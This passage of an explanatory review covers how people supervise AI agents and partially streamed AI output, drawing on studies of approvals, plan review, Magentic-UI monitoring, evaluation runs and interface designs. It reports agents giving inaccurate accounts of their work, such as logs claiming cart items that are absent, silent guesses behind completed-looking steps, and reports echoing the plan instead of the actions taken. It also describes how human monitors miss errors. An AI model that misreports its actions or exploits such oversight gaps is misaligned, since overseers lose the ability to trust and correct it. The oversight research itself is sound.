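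People can approve fewer of an agent's actions without supervising it less. A user who lets the agent run without approvals, but follows the log and stops it when it opens the wrong folder, supervises it better than one who clicks "yes" forty times without reading the requests. Anthropic interprets its data this way, arguing that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

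The data are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The two rates are separate averages, so the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as the study acknowledges, and people who find the agent frustrating may give up on it before they gain much experience. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people stopped the right runs.

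In about 32 percent of interruptions, the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical information. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5 percent, the user had changed the requirements. In another 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. These cases are a rare record of people relying on an agent's partial work in everyday use. But Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and nobody measured whether the users in that 7 percent would have been better off waiting.

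A high approval rate is hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's newsletter *the human in the loop illusion* reports, second-hand, that users approve 93 percent of agents' permission requests. Even if the figure is right, it could reflect good supervision, provided the approved requests were harmless and users refused the rest because they weren't.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, 70.1 percent of survey respondents said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky, as the stopping rule recommends. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely made a person "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. The interviews suggest that an agent's visible reasoning helps only when people can keep up with it.

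*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. If so, experienced users could interrupt more often and still miss more mistakes. The usage data can't rule this out, because they don't include the bad runs that nobody stopped.

### Reviewing the plan or the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people earlier improves the result. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. These participants were therefore judging partial output. The agent used GPT-3.5,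 an old and relatively weak model.

| Correct results | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Involving people helped when they had something specific to fix. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. People who could split the step sometimes rescued the task, though most did not. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people watching the steps could correct that.

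When the plan was already good, editing it could lower the success rate. In the alarm task, the groups that could edit the plan succeeded 75 and 82 percent of the time, compared with 95 and 89 percent for the groups that couldn't. Across all six tasks, no form of involvement made a clear difference.

Participants also said whether they trusted that the plan could lead to a correct outcome. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87 percent trusted the three flawed plans, and the same percentage trusted the three good ones. These averages come from the published results for each task. Being able to edit the plans didn't help people tell the flawed plans from the good ones.

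The ratings are an imperfect test of judgement, because the experts' verdict on a plan didn't always match what happened. The experts considered the plan for paying the credit card bill flawed, yet the agent completed that task correctly 78 percent of the time without any help, so trusting the plan was reasonable. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust. It never worked unless someone edited it, but more than 80 percent of those who couldn't edit it trusted it.

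People who reviewed the plan also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and those who reviewed both the plan and the steps needed about ten minutes more in a study meant to last thirty. Reviewing the plan lowered people's confidence in the planning, and reviewing the steps lowered their confidence in the execution. Their trust was no more accurate, so the lower confidence didn't seem to make them more careful about bad runs in particular.

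### Overseeing an agent that uses a computer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people supervised three live runs at once, which is closer to ordinary use than judging one finished answer. One task involved aquarium prices for a family, and it went wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state. One learned this because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

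People didn't always intervene when they noticed a problem. One participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. In another task, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display and compared it with the standard log, using finished runs. The display listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unmet or unknown, and listed the agent's assumptions. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

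| | Standard log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

(The counts in the first two rows follow from the published averages.)

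People caught the same number of errors with both displays. They found them about 40 seconds faster with the new one, though with so few people this could be chance. They were also more confident with the new display, especially when they were wrong, but the evidence for that increase is only slightly stronger. The agent's own claims may have contributed to the increase, because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the log recorded it as met, even if the log was wrong.

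These figures give a rough idea of what a check is worth. Suppose the supervisor in the folder example can pause the agent for four minutes and catches 54 percent of bad runs, as people did here, without any false alarms. The average loss is 4 minutes for the check plus 0.1 × 0.46 × 200 = 9.2 minutes from bad runs she misses, or 13.2 minutes in total. That is better than the 20 minutes from letting the agent continue, but worse than the 9 minutes from stopping it straight away. If a needless stop cost 60 minutes instead of 10, stopping would cost 54 minutes on average, and the check would be the best option. (People may of course do better or worse on a live run than on a finished one.)

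The way people supervise a computer-using agent may affect how often they encounter problematic actions more than it affects their ability to correct them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a 2026 comparison of oversight strategies by Chaoran Chen and colleagues that found this pattern.

### Why a plausible plan proves little

In Grunde-McLaughlin's second study, people judged an agent's finished runs with the help of a summary. They caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. This ranking is tentative because each summary was used with different tasks, and the gap between the best and the worst is only about six judgements. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, as in one comment that the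 steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

People may approve an agent's plan because it covers the whole request, looks organised, and resembles what they would have done, but these qualities show only that the agent understood the task. For example, the step "Find the youth ticket price" looks the same on the screen after the agent has failed to find the price and guessed. A supervisor who approves the plan and then follows its headings may never see the guess.

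Good plans also fail often. He et al. examined 717 cases in which the agent had a high-quality plan, and the result was wrong in 235 (33 percent). In nearly half of those failures, the agent chose the right action at each step but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. A more capable agent would presumably fail less often, but supervisors would still have to check such details in the agent's actions, because the plan can't show them.

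Comparing the final report with the plan may not reveal the problem either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents departed further from their plans, the sequence of steps implied by their reports resembled the plan more than the actions they had taken. The measure was crude, since most reports contained only a few claims. Even so, a report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it. The supervisor has to compare both with the log. (Some interfaces ask people questions about a plan before they can approve it.)

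### Watching a test of a model

The same decisions come up when someone watches an evaluation, a test of how well a model performs a set of tasks. Suppose a team is testing a new version of its model on 1,000 tasks. After 100 tasks, with six hours left to run, the new version has scored 30 percent, while the old version scored 55 percent on the same tasks. The new version may be worse, or the test may be faulty, perhaps because a tool the model needs has failed to load.

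If the test is faulty, stopping it saves 360 minutes of machine time. If it isn't, stopping and restarting wastes, say, 40 minutes. The break-even chance is 40/400, or 10 percent, so the team should stop if it thinks a fault is any more likely than that. Opening a few of the failed tasks first could settle the question in a couple of minutes. A string of error messages from the tool points to a fault, while well-formed wrong answers suggest that the new version really is worse. (The early score may also be unrepresentative if easy or hard tasks finish first.)

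A poor partial score is sometimes enough to answer the team's question, although it is not by itself a reason to call the run broken. If a model has only 300 tasks right after the first 800 of 1,000, its final score can't exceed 50 percent, so a team that would release it only at 60 percent can stop the run there.

The risk is that people stop runs because the scores are disappointing and then start again. Suppose a model's true score is 50 percent, and the team stops any run scoring below 50 percent halfway through 1,000 tasks. If each run varies like a fresh random sample of tasks, the completed runs will overstate the true score by about 0.9 percentage points on average. That hardly matters when two versions differ widely, but it could change the result of a close comparison. The team can avoid this by writing down in advance what counts as a fault and by reporting the runs it stopped.

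A high interim score can be misleading too, because it gives the team no reason to check for faults. If someone has accidentally left the answers in a folder that the model can read, the score will climb smoothly. The team will find the fault only if it also inspects some of the successful tasks. There seem to be no published experiments on how people make these decisions while an evaluation is running.

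## Interface designs that reduce harmful early reliance

A team watching an unfinished evaluation can follow better rules, and a designer can also change what the interface shows and what its buttons do. Designers can hold back part of the output, mark the output as provisional, make people think before they act, or make early actions easy to reverse. Researchers have tested some of these ideas, mostly on finished AI output. For output that is still arriving, designers have to rely largely on reasoning and advice from other practitioners.

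These designs can also do harm, because many early actions are sensible. Anything that makes people slower to accept wrong output may also delay them when the output is right.

### Holding back unfinished claims

tianpan.co's *The Streaming Token the User Acted On Too Soon* (2026), an article for software developers, imagines someone asking an AI assistant whether a configuration change is safe to release. The reply begins "Yes, you can deploy this safely", and the user clicks the button. The sentence then continues with an exception for one region, where the change isn't safe yet.

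One remedy is to hold back tokens until a sentence is complete and then display the whole sentence. Caption software that hides the last few words works on a similar principle. In this example, the user would see the exception together with the "yes". The article puts the delay at a fraction of a second, which is true of a fast model, but at ten tokens a second a 30-token sentence takes three seconds.

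Showing an answer one whole sentence at a time doesn't help if the first sentence says "yes" and the exception comes in the next one. The article considers one case where the exception arrives 300 milliseconds after the "yes", which leaves almost no time to click, and another where it arrives after the assistant has spent four seconds using another program. The second case is more dangerous because people have time to act on the "yes". This design would probably miss it, since a model would usually finish its sentence before using another program. Showing whole sections at a time would catch more reversals, but people would wait longer for the first text.

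tianpan.co also proposes streaming the explanation while holding back the verdict, such as a yes or no or a recommended command. The article would release the verdict once the model has finished writing it. To guard against later reversals, the software would have to hold it until the entire reply is complete, and then check that it still matches the reply's conclusion.

Delaying the verdict until the reply is finished may not slow most readers, because a fast model can finish a 600-token reply when the reader is only a tenth of the way through the explanation. The delay affects people who want only the verdict. If acting on a verdict that later reverses would waste an hour of their time, waiting ten seconds for the reply to finish is worthwhile when more than about 0.3 percent of verdicts reverse. If the mistake would waste only 30 seconds, more than a third of verdicts would have to reverse.

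The design fails if the explanation reveals the verdict. Someone who reads that the old connections have all closed may decide the release is safe without waiting for the "yes". The software also has to identify which words are the verdict, so the developer must have the model write it separately or put it last.

The article gives no measurements for any of these proposals, and there seems to be no published experiment on streaming an explanation while holding back its conclusion. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites the closest evidence, an experiment in which removing direct answers reduced overreliance. People often took longer without the answers, and they didn't reliably get better at judging when to rely on the model. Removing an answer is also a bigger change than delaying it by ten seconds.

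Another option is to show the text as it arrives but delay the buttons that act on it. Ably's developer documentation, *Completion and cancellation*, describes a signal that marks the end of a reply, which an application can use to switch on its controls. A "Deploy" button could stay inactive until that signal arrives. The "Stop" button should work throughout, so that people can still cancel a misunderstood request. However, people could still copy a command into another window before the reply is complete.

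An interface that shows a running estimate can withhold the percentage until a minimum number of items have finished. Without that minimum, a system that passes its first ten tasks would show a failure rate of 0 percent, and the usual formula would give a margin of error of zero. But a system that fails a quarter of all tasks has a 5.6 percent chance of passing ten in a row. After 100 passes in a row, the team could rule out a failure rate much above 3 percent, provided the tasks ran in random order.

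Hiding the percentage can keep the team from noticing that a run is broken. If the first 20 tasks all end in the same error message, the team needs to know immediately, so the display should still report such errors. A minimum sample also does not prevent bias from the order in which tasks finish, as when the short tasks finish first.

### Marking output as provisional

An application can display unfinished text in grey, rather than hiding it, and turn it black when it is complete. An article on tianpan.co argues that this is better than a spinning icon, which shows that more text is coming but not that it may contradict what people have just read. It is hard to decide when to change the colour. If each sentence turns black as it ends, it will look settled while later sentences can still reverse it. If everything stays grey until the end, people have to read the whole reply in faint text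 and may stop noticing the colour. The article includes no test of either version.

Designers can show a running estimate with an interval or with its recent history. The two worked about equally well in the chart experiment by Patil and colleagues. Neither would reveal whether the finished tasks are mostly easy ones, which would require the display to show how many tasks of each type have finished.

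A display can also tell people when something important has changed. Suppose a supervisor approves a release when the failure rate is 5 percent. The software could record the rate she saw and alert her if the rate later crosses her limit of 8 percent. In the example with 800 short tasks and 200 long ones, she would get that alert after about 75 of the long tasks. Alerting her to every change would be useless, because the rate changes hundreds of times before then.

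For text, the notice should appear beside the sentence that turned out to be wrong, since a correction at the bottom is easy to miss. It should also repeat the original claim, because doing so slightly reduced people's reliance on outdated news reports in the study by Wong and colleagues. But the software would need another model to detect the contradiction, and that model would miss some reversals and raise some false alarms. Someone who has already closed the window would need an email or a message on their phone.

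### Highlighting doubtful claims

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested colour-coded warnings on finished AI answers. People imagined buying vehicles for a delivery service and had to choose the car with more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. The AI tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. But in the last task, where the tool often gave the wrong cargo space for one car, 47 percent of its users chose correctly, compared with 93 percent of search engine users.

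The second experiment gave 120 people an AI search tool based on the older model GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw red highlighting on measurements the model had given a probability of 50 percent or less. The third saw the same red highlighting, plus green highlighting on all other measurements.

| | No highlights | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the tool tended to err | 26% | 53% | 58% |
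| Rated reliability (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Accuracy was high in all three groups on the two easier tasks, so there was no sign that highlights led people away from right answers. The gain on the last task came mostly from people checking the AI's answers. Among people who started that task by asking for a full comparison of the two cars, 15 of the 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question, while almost nobody without highlights did.

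The experiment gave the highlights two advantages they wouldn't normally have. The researchers supplied the model with the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so the errors fell mostly where the model had low confidence, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. In ordinary use, a model can be confidently wrong and may repeat the mistake when asked again.

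Highlighting can worsen harmful reliance when it marks errors as correct. Suppose ten of 100 measurements are wrong. The software marks 15 in red, including six of the wrong ones, and the other 85 in green. A user who checks only the red ones will miss four errors, all of which the software has marked as correct. If the software used only red highlights, it would leave those four unmarked.

Spatharioti and colleagues cite an experiment with programmers by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues. In it, highlighting the code that people were likely to edit was more effective than highlighting the code to which the model had assigned a low probability.

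Highlights of this kind could work with streamed text, because each token's probability is available as soon as the model generates it. But a low probability is a sign that a particular word or number may be wrong, not that a later sentence will reverse the advice. A model could assign a very high probability to "Yes" as the first word of its reply and still add an exception at the end.

### Judging first or pausing

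Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can see or accept a system's advice. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI gave complete advice that was right three times out of four.

Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about the AI's confidence. Others met one of three forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the advice, or make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. These are the results for choosing the ingredient to remove:

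| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but on questions where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the published averages imply that accuracy after correct advice fell from about 72 percent to 67 percent. This estimate is rough because those averages include statistical adjustments. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex.

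The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether a 30-second wait is enough by itself. Tan and colleagues added delays to a chatbot, which made its replies seem more thoughtful but didn't change how people used it. A wait may help only if people use it to form their own answer, as Buçinca and colleagues hoped their participants would.

Making experts commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice has a similar trade-off. In Riccardo Fogliato's experiment, veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional reading were less likely to accept the AI's finished advice, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't take longer over the task, but they found the advice less useful and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. In a hospital, the drop in second opinions could cancel much of the benefit.

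An application that streams its replies could ask users for their own answer while the model is still generating, which would make use of the waiting time. This suits people who can form an opinion without help, such as a radiologist or an experienced buyer. It makes little sense for someone who asked because they had no idea of the answer, since they would probably type anything to get past the request.

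### Questions about an AI-written plan

People who use AI agents often have to review a plan as well as an answer. In the experiment by He and colleagues, letting people edit plans didn't help them tell good plans from flawed ones. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether specific questions would help.

In one study, 214 people reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Each task came with a plan and a finished draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained an error that carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step, or several irrelevant steps.

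After seeing both and rating how ready they were, one group had to choose a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it accepted or rejected the output.

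People asked to think about assumptions accepted flawed output least often, and people asked to consider what might fail accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. This suggests that asking about assumptions is better than asking what might fail, but it doesn't establish that either is better than asking nothing. The assumptions group also rejected sound output least often, although those differences could be due to chance. There was no sign that either question made people reject more sound output.

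A second analysis in the same paper seems to contradict the first. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it found that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of writing accurate feedback. It also ranked all four groups in the opposite order from the raw results and showed higher accuracy on tasks with errors, although the raw accuracy on those tasks was lower. The analysis may have mistakenly estimated the odds of inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, it would support the assumptions question, even compared with the control group. Until the researchers clarify this, the evidence that the question works is weak.

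People rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, but it didn't significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group. They also found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions question alone.

All the participants had seen the finished draft before answering, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent pauses after planning. The questions might be more useful then, because the user could correct a false assumption before the agent acts on it. For example, an agent comparing ticket prices could ask the user to confirm that the family lives outside the state.

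### Making an early action safe

Designers can also let people act early and reduce the damage when the final output differs from the partial one. Email services do this with an "undo send" button. The service holds the message for a few seconds after the user clicks "Send", because it can't recall the message once it has left.

AI applications can hold back actions in the same way. Genkit's *Pause generation using interrupts*, a guide for developers, describes an agent that is about to spend money. The model fills in the amount, the software pauses, and the model continues once the person has approved or refused. tianpan.co advises never carrying out an action from an unfinished message, because a reply that begins "I'll go ahead and restart the service" may continue with "after you confirm the maintenance window".

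A fixed delay can be too short. The office worker choosing between two suppliers gets the final answer three minutes after the first paragraph, so a 30-second undo period would end long before any reversal. The software should instead hold the order until the output is complete and the worker has had time to read it.

Letting the worker act early on an order they can still cancel is better than making them wait only if they notice enough of the reversals. As before, 8 percent of answers reverse, a mistaken order loses 60 minutes, and waiting takes 3. If the worker catches a reversal in time, cancelling the held order takes 5 minutes. If they catch 70 percent of reversals, the average loss from acting early is 0.08 × (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60), or about 1.7 minutes, so they should act early. If they catch fewer than about 41 percent, they should wait, so a clear alert is as important as the undo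 button.

Dominik Moritz, Danyel Fisher and colleagues applied the same idea to data analysis in *Trust, but Verify* (2017), and called it optimistic visualization. An analyst sees an approximate chart immediately and keeps working while the computer calculates the exact one in the background. The analyst can later compare the two charts to find out whether an early conclusion was wrong.

The researchers tried this with five expert analysts in a laboratory and with three teams at Microsoft. The analysts reported feeling more confident in their results and used the feature to check early findings. The partial outputs came from databases rather than AI models. The study had no comparison group and did not count wrong decisions, so it shows that analysts liked the method but not that it reduced harm.

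Optimistic visualization becomes harder to use when each conclusion builds on the last. If an analyst relies on ten estimates, each with an independent 3 percent chance of being badly wrong, the chance that at least one is badly wrong is 26 percent. An error in the second estimate could undermine the eight that follow. The software would need to record which decisions depended on which charts, and the analyst would have to redo some of the work. Even then, people may keep reasoning from a figure they know is wrong, as some readers do with corrected news.

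Some actions can't be made safe this way. If a new version of a company's software gives bad advice, withdrawing that version won't undo the harm to customers who have already followed the advice. The company can still limit the harm by releasing the new version to a hundred customers first.

### Redesigning an evaluation display

These ideas can be combined in the evaluation of 1,000 tasks. Of the 800 short tasks, 5 percent fail, and of the 200 long ones, 40 percent fail. The team will release the system if no more than 8 percent of all tasks fail. The long tasks finish last, and the supervisor looks at the screen when only the short ones are done.

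| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Not shown separately | 800 of 800 finished, 5% failed |
| Long tasks | Not shown separately | 0 of 200 finished, no result yet |
| Whole test | 5% failed (interval 4.3–5.7%) | Final result between 4% and 24% |
| What the supervisor does | Approves the release | Waits |

The old display shows a combined percentage well below the 8 percent limit, with a narrow interval around it. The supervisor approves the release, but the final failure rate is 12 percent. The new display leaves out the combined percentage because it describes a test of only short tasks. It shows only the range that the final result must fall in, and the limit lies inside that range.

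The new display has only made the supervisor wait. The team can shorten the wait by picking 40 long tasks at random, starting them at the beginning of the run, and showing no long-task results until all 40 have finished. If 16 of them fail, the estimated failure rate for long tasks is 40 percent, with an interval of about 26 to 54 percent. Adding the short-task results gives a final failure rate of roughly 9 to 15 percent. The supervisor can then reject the release and start investigating while the other 160 long tasks are still running.

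If only 2 of the 40 fail, she could also approve the release without waiting for the remaining results. The true failure rate for long tasks would be unlikely to exceed 17 percent, and even at 17 percent, the whole test would end with a failure rate of 7.4 percent.

This display prevents one harmful early decision and allows some useful ones, but the team must know in advance which differences between tasks matter. If the system fails mainly on tasks in Spanish, and those happen to finish last, separating short tasks from long ones won't reveal the problem. Starting 40 long tasks early may also delay some of the short ones.

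People might also misread or ignore a new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer summary of an agent's work made people more confident, but they caught no more errors. Teams that adopt a new display should therefore test whether it changes their supervisors' decisions.

### Why trust ratings aren't enough

The *PaperTrail* experiment shows what can go wrong with testing such a display by asking people how much they trust it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built an interface that breaks an AI answer into claims and matches them with evidence from scientific papers. It marks claims without support and lists relevant points that the answer left out.

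In a test of the new interface, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited AI-written drafts about missions to Mars. Each person completed one task with the new interface and another with ordinary source links. The drafts and answers were finished text.

| | Source links | *PaperTrail* |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

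People reported significantly less trust in the AI, but their reliance on it did not fall significantly, and they kept about as much of its text as before. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the interface had made them more careful. Many blamed the time limit of roughly 20 minutes per task, and some complained about slow responses. One wrote that they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

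In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or effort, and argue that researchers should measure overreliance itself.

The measure of reliance has to be the right one, too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated it as

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of word changes}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

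after removing common words such as "the". Suppose two people each replace 75 of the 300 remaining words in a draft. One removes a false claim, and the other only improves the style. Both score 0.75. The measure shows how much of the AI's text people kept, but not whether they kept its mistakes. It also doesn't record when they decided, so it can't detect early reliance.

### An experiment with planted reversals

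Researchers could test whether a design reduces harmful early reliance by extending the earlier idea of comparing streamed and complete replies. Participants would make a series of choices between two suppliers, with an AI recommendation for each choice, and would be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group would see streamed replies. The second would see each reply all at once, when the stream would have ended. The third would see the explanation stream but receive the verdict only at the end. People in the first and third groups could choose a supplier at any time.

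Most replies would keep the same recommendation throughout, but the researchers would plant a reversal in a few. The later recommendation should usually be the right one, but not always, or the experiment would be biased in favour of waiting. Reversals need to be rare because if half of the replies contained one, participants would soon learn to read every reply to the end.

The software would log when each person chose, how much text had appeared, and which lines were visible on the screen, because someone can choose after the correction has appeared but before reading it. A notice at the top of the reply might help that person much more than delaying the verdict would.

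The researchers should report two rates separately:

- **Harmful early action:** when the reply corrects its first answer, how often people choose the wrong supplier before the correction appears.
- **Needless waiting:** when the answer doesn't change, how often people wait for the end of the reply before choosing the supplier it recommended at the start.

The group that sees only complete replies is needed for comparison because some people will choose wrongly even after reading everything. If 20 percent of the streaming group choose wrongly on the corrected replies, and 8 percent do so with complete replies, then streaming accounts for about 12 percentage points of the streaming group's error rate. People in the delayed-verdict group can't act on a premature verdict, but they may still guess the verdict from the explanation and choose early.

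If researchers expect a delayed verdict to cut harmful early action from 30 percent to 15 percent, they need about 120 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This counts only the first corrected reply each person sees. Later ones are less informative about ordinary behaviour, because people who have just been misled will probably be more careful. That change is also worth studying, since real users learn from experience too.

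Participants also need a realistic reason both to hurry and to be careful. Researchers could let people leave as soon as they finish, but add five minutes of work for each wrong choice. If a reply takes another 20 seconds to complete after its first recommendation, acting early saves time on average when fewer than about 7 percent of recommendations reverse, assuming the final one is right.

The two rates alone don't show which design is better. Suppose people in the streaming group act early on 60 of every 100 replies, regardless of whether the recommendation will change. If ten recommendations reverse, people lose 30 minutes to six harmful early choices and spend about 13 minutes waiting for the other 40 replies. The total of 43 minutes is worse than the 33 minutes that people lose by waiting for every reply. If only five reverse, the streaming group behaves the same way but loses about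 28 minutes, which is less than it would lose by waiting for every reply.
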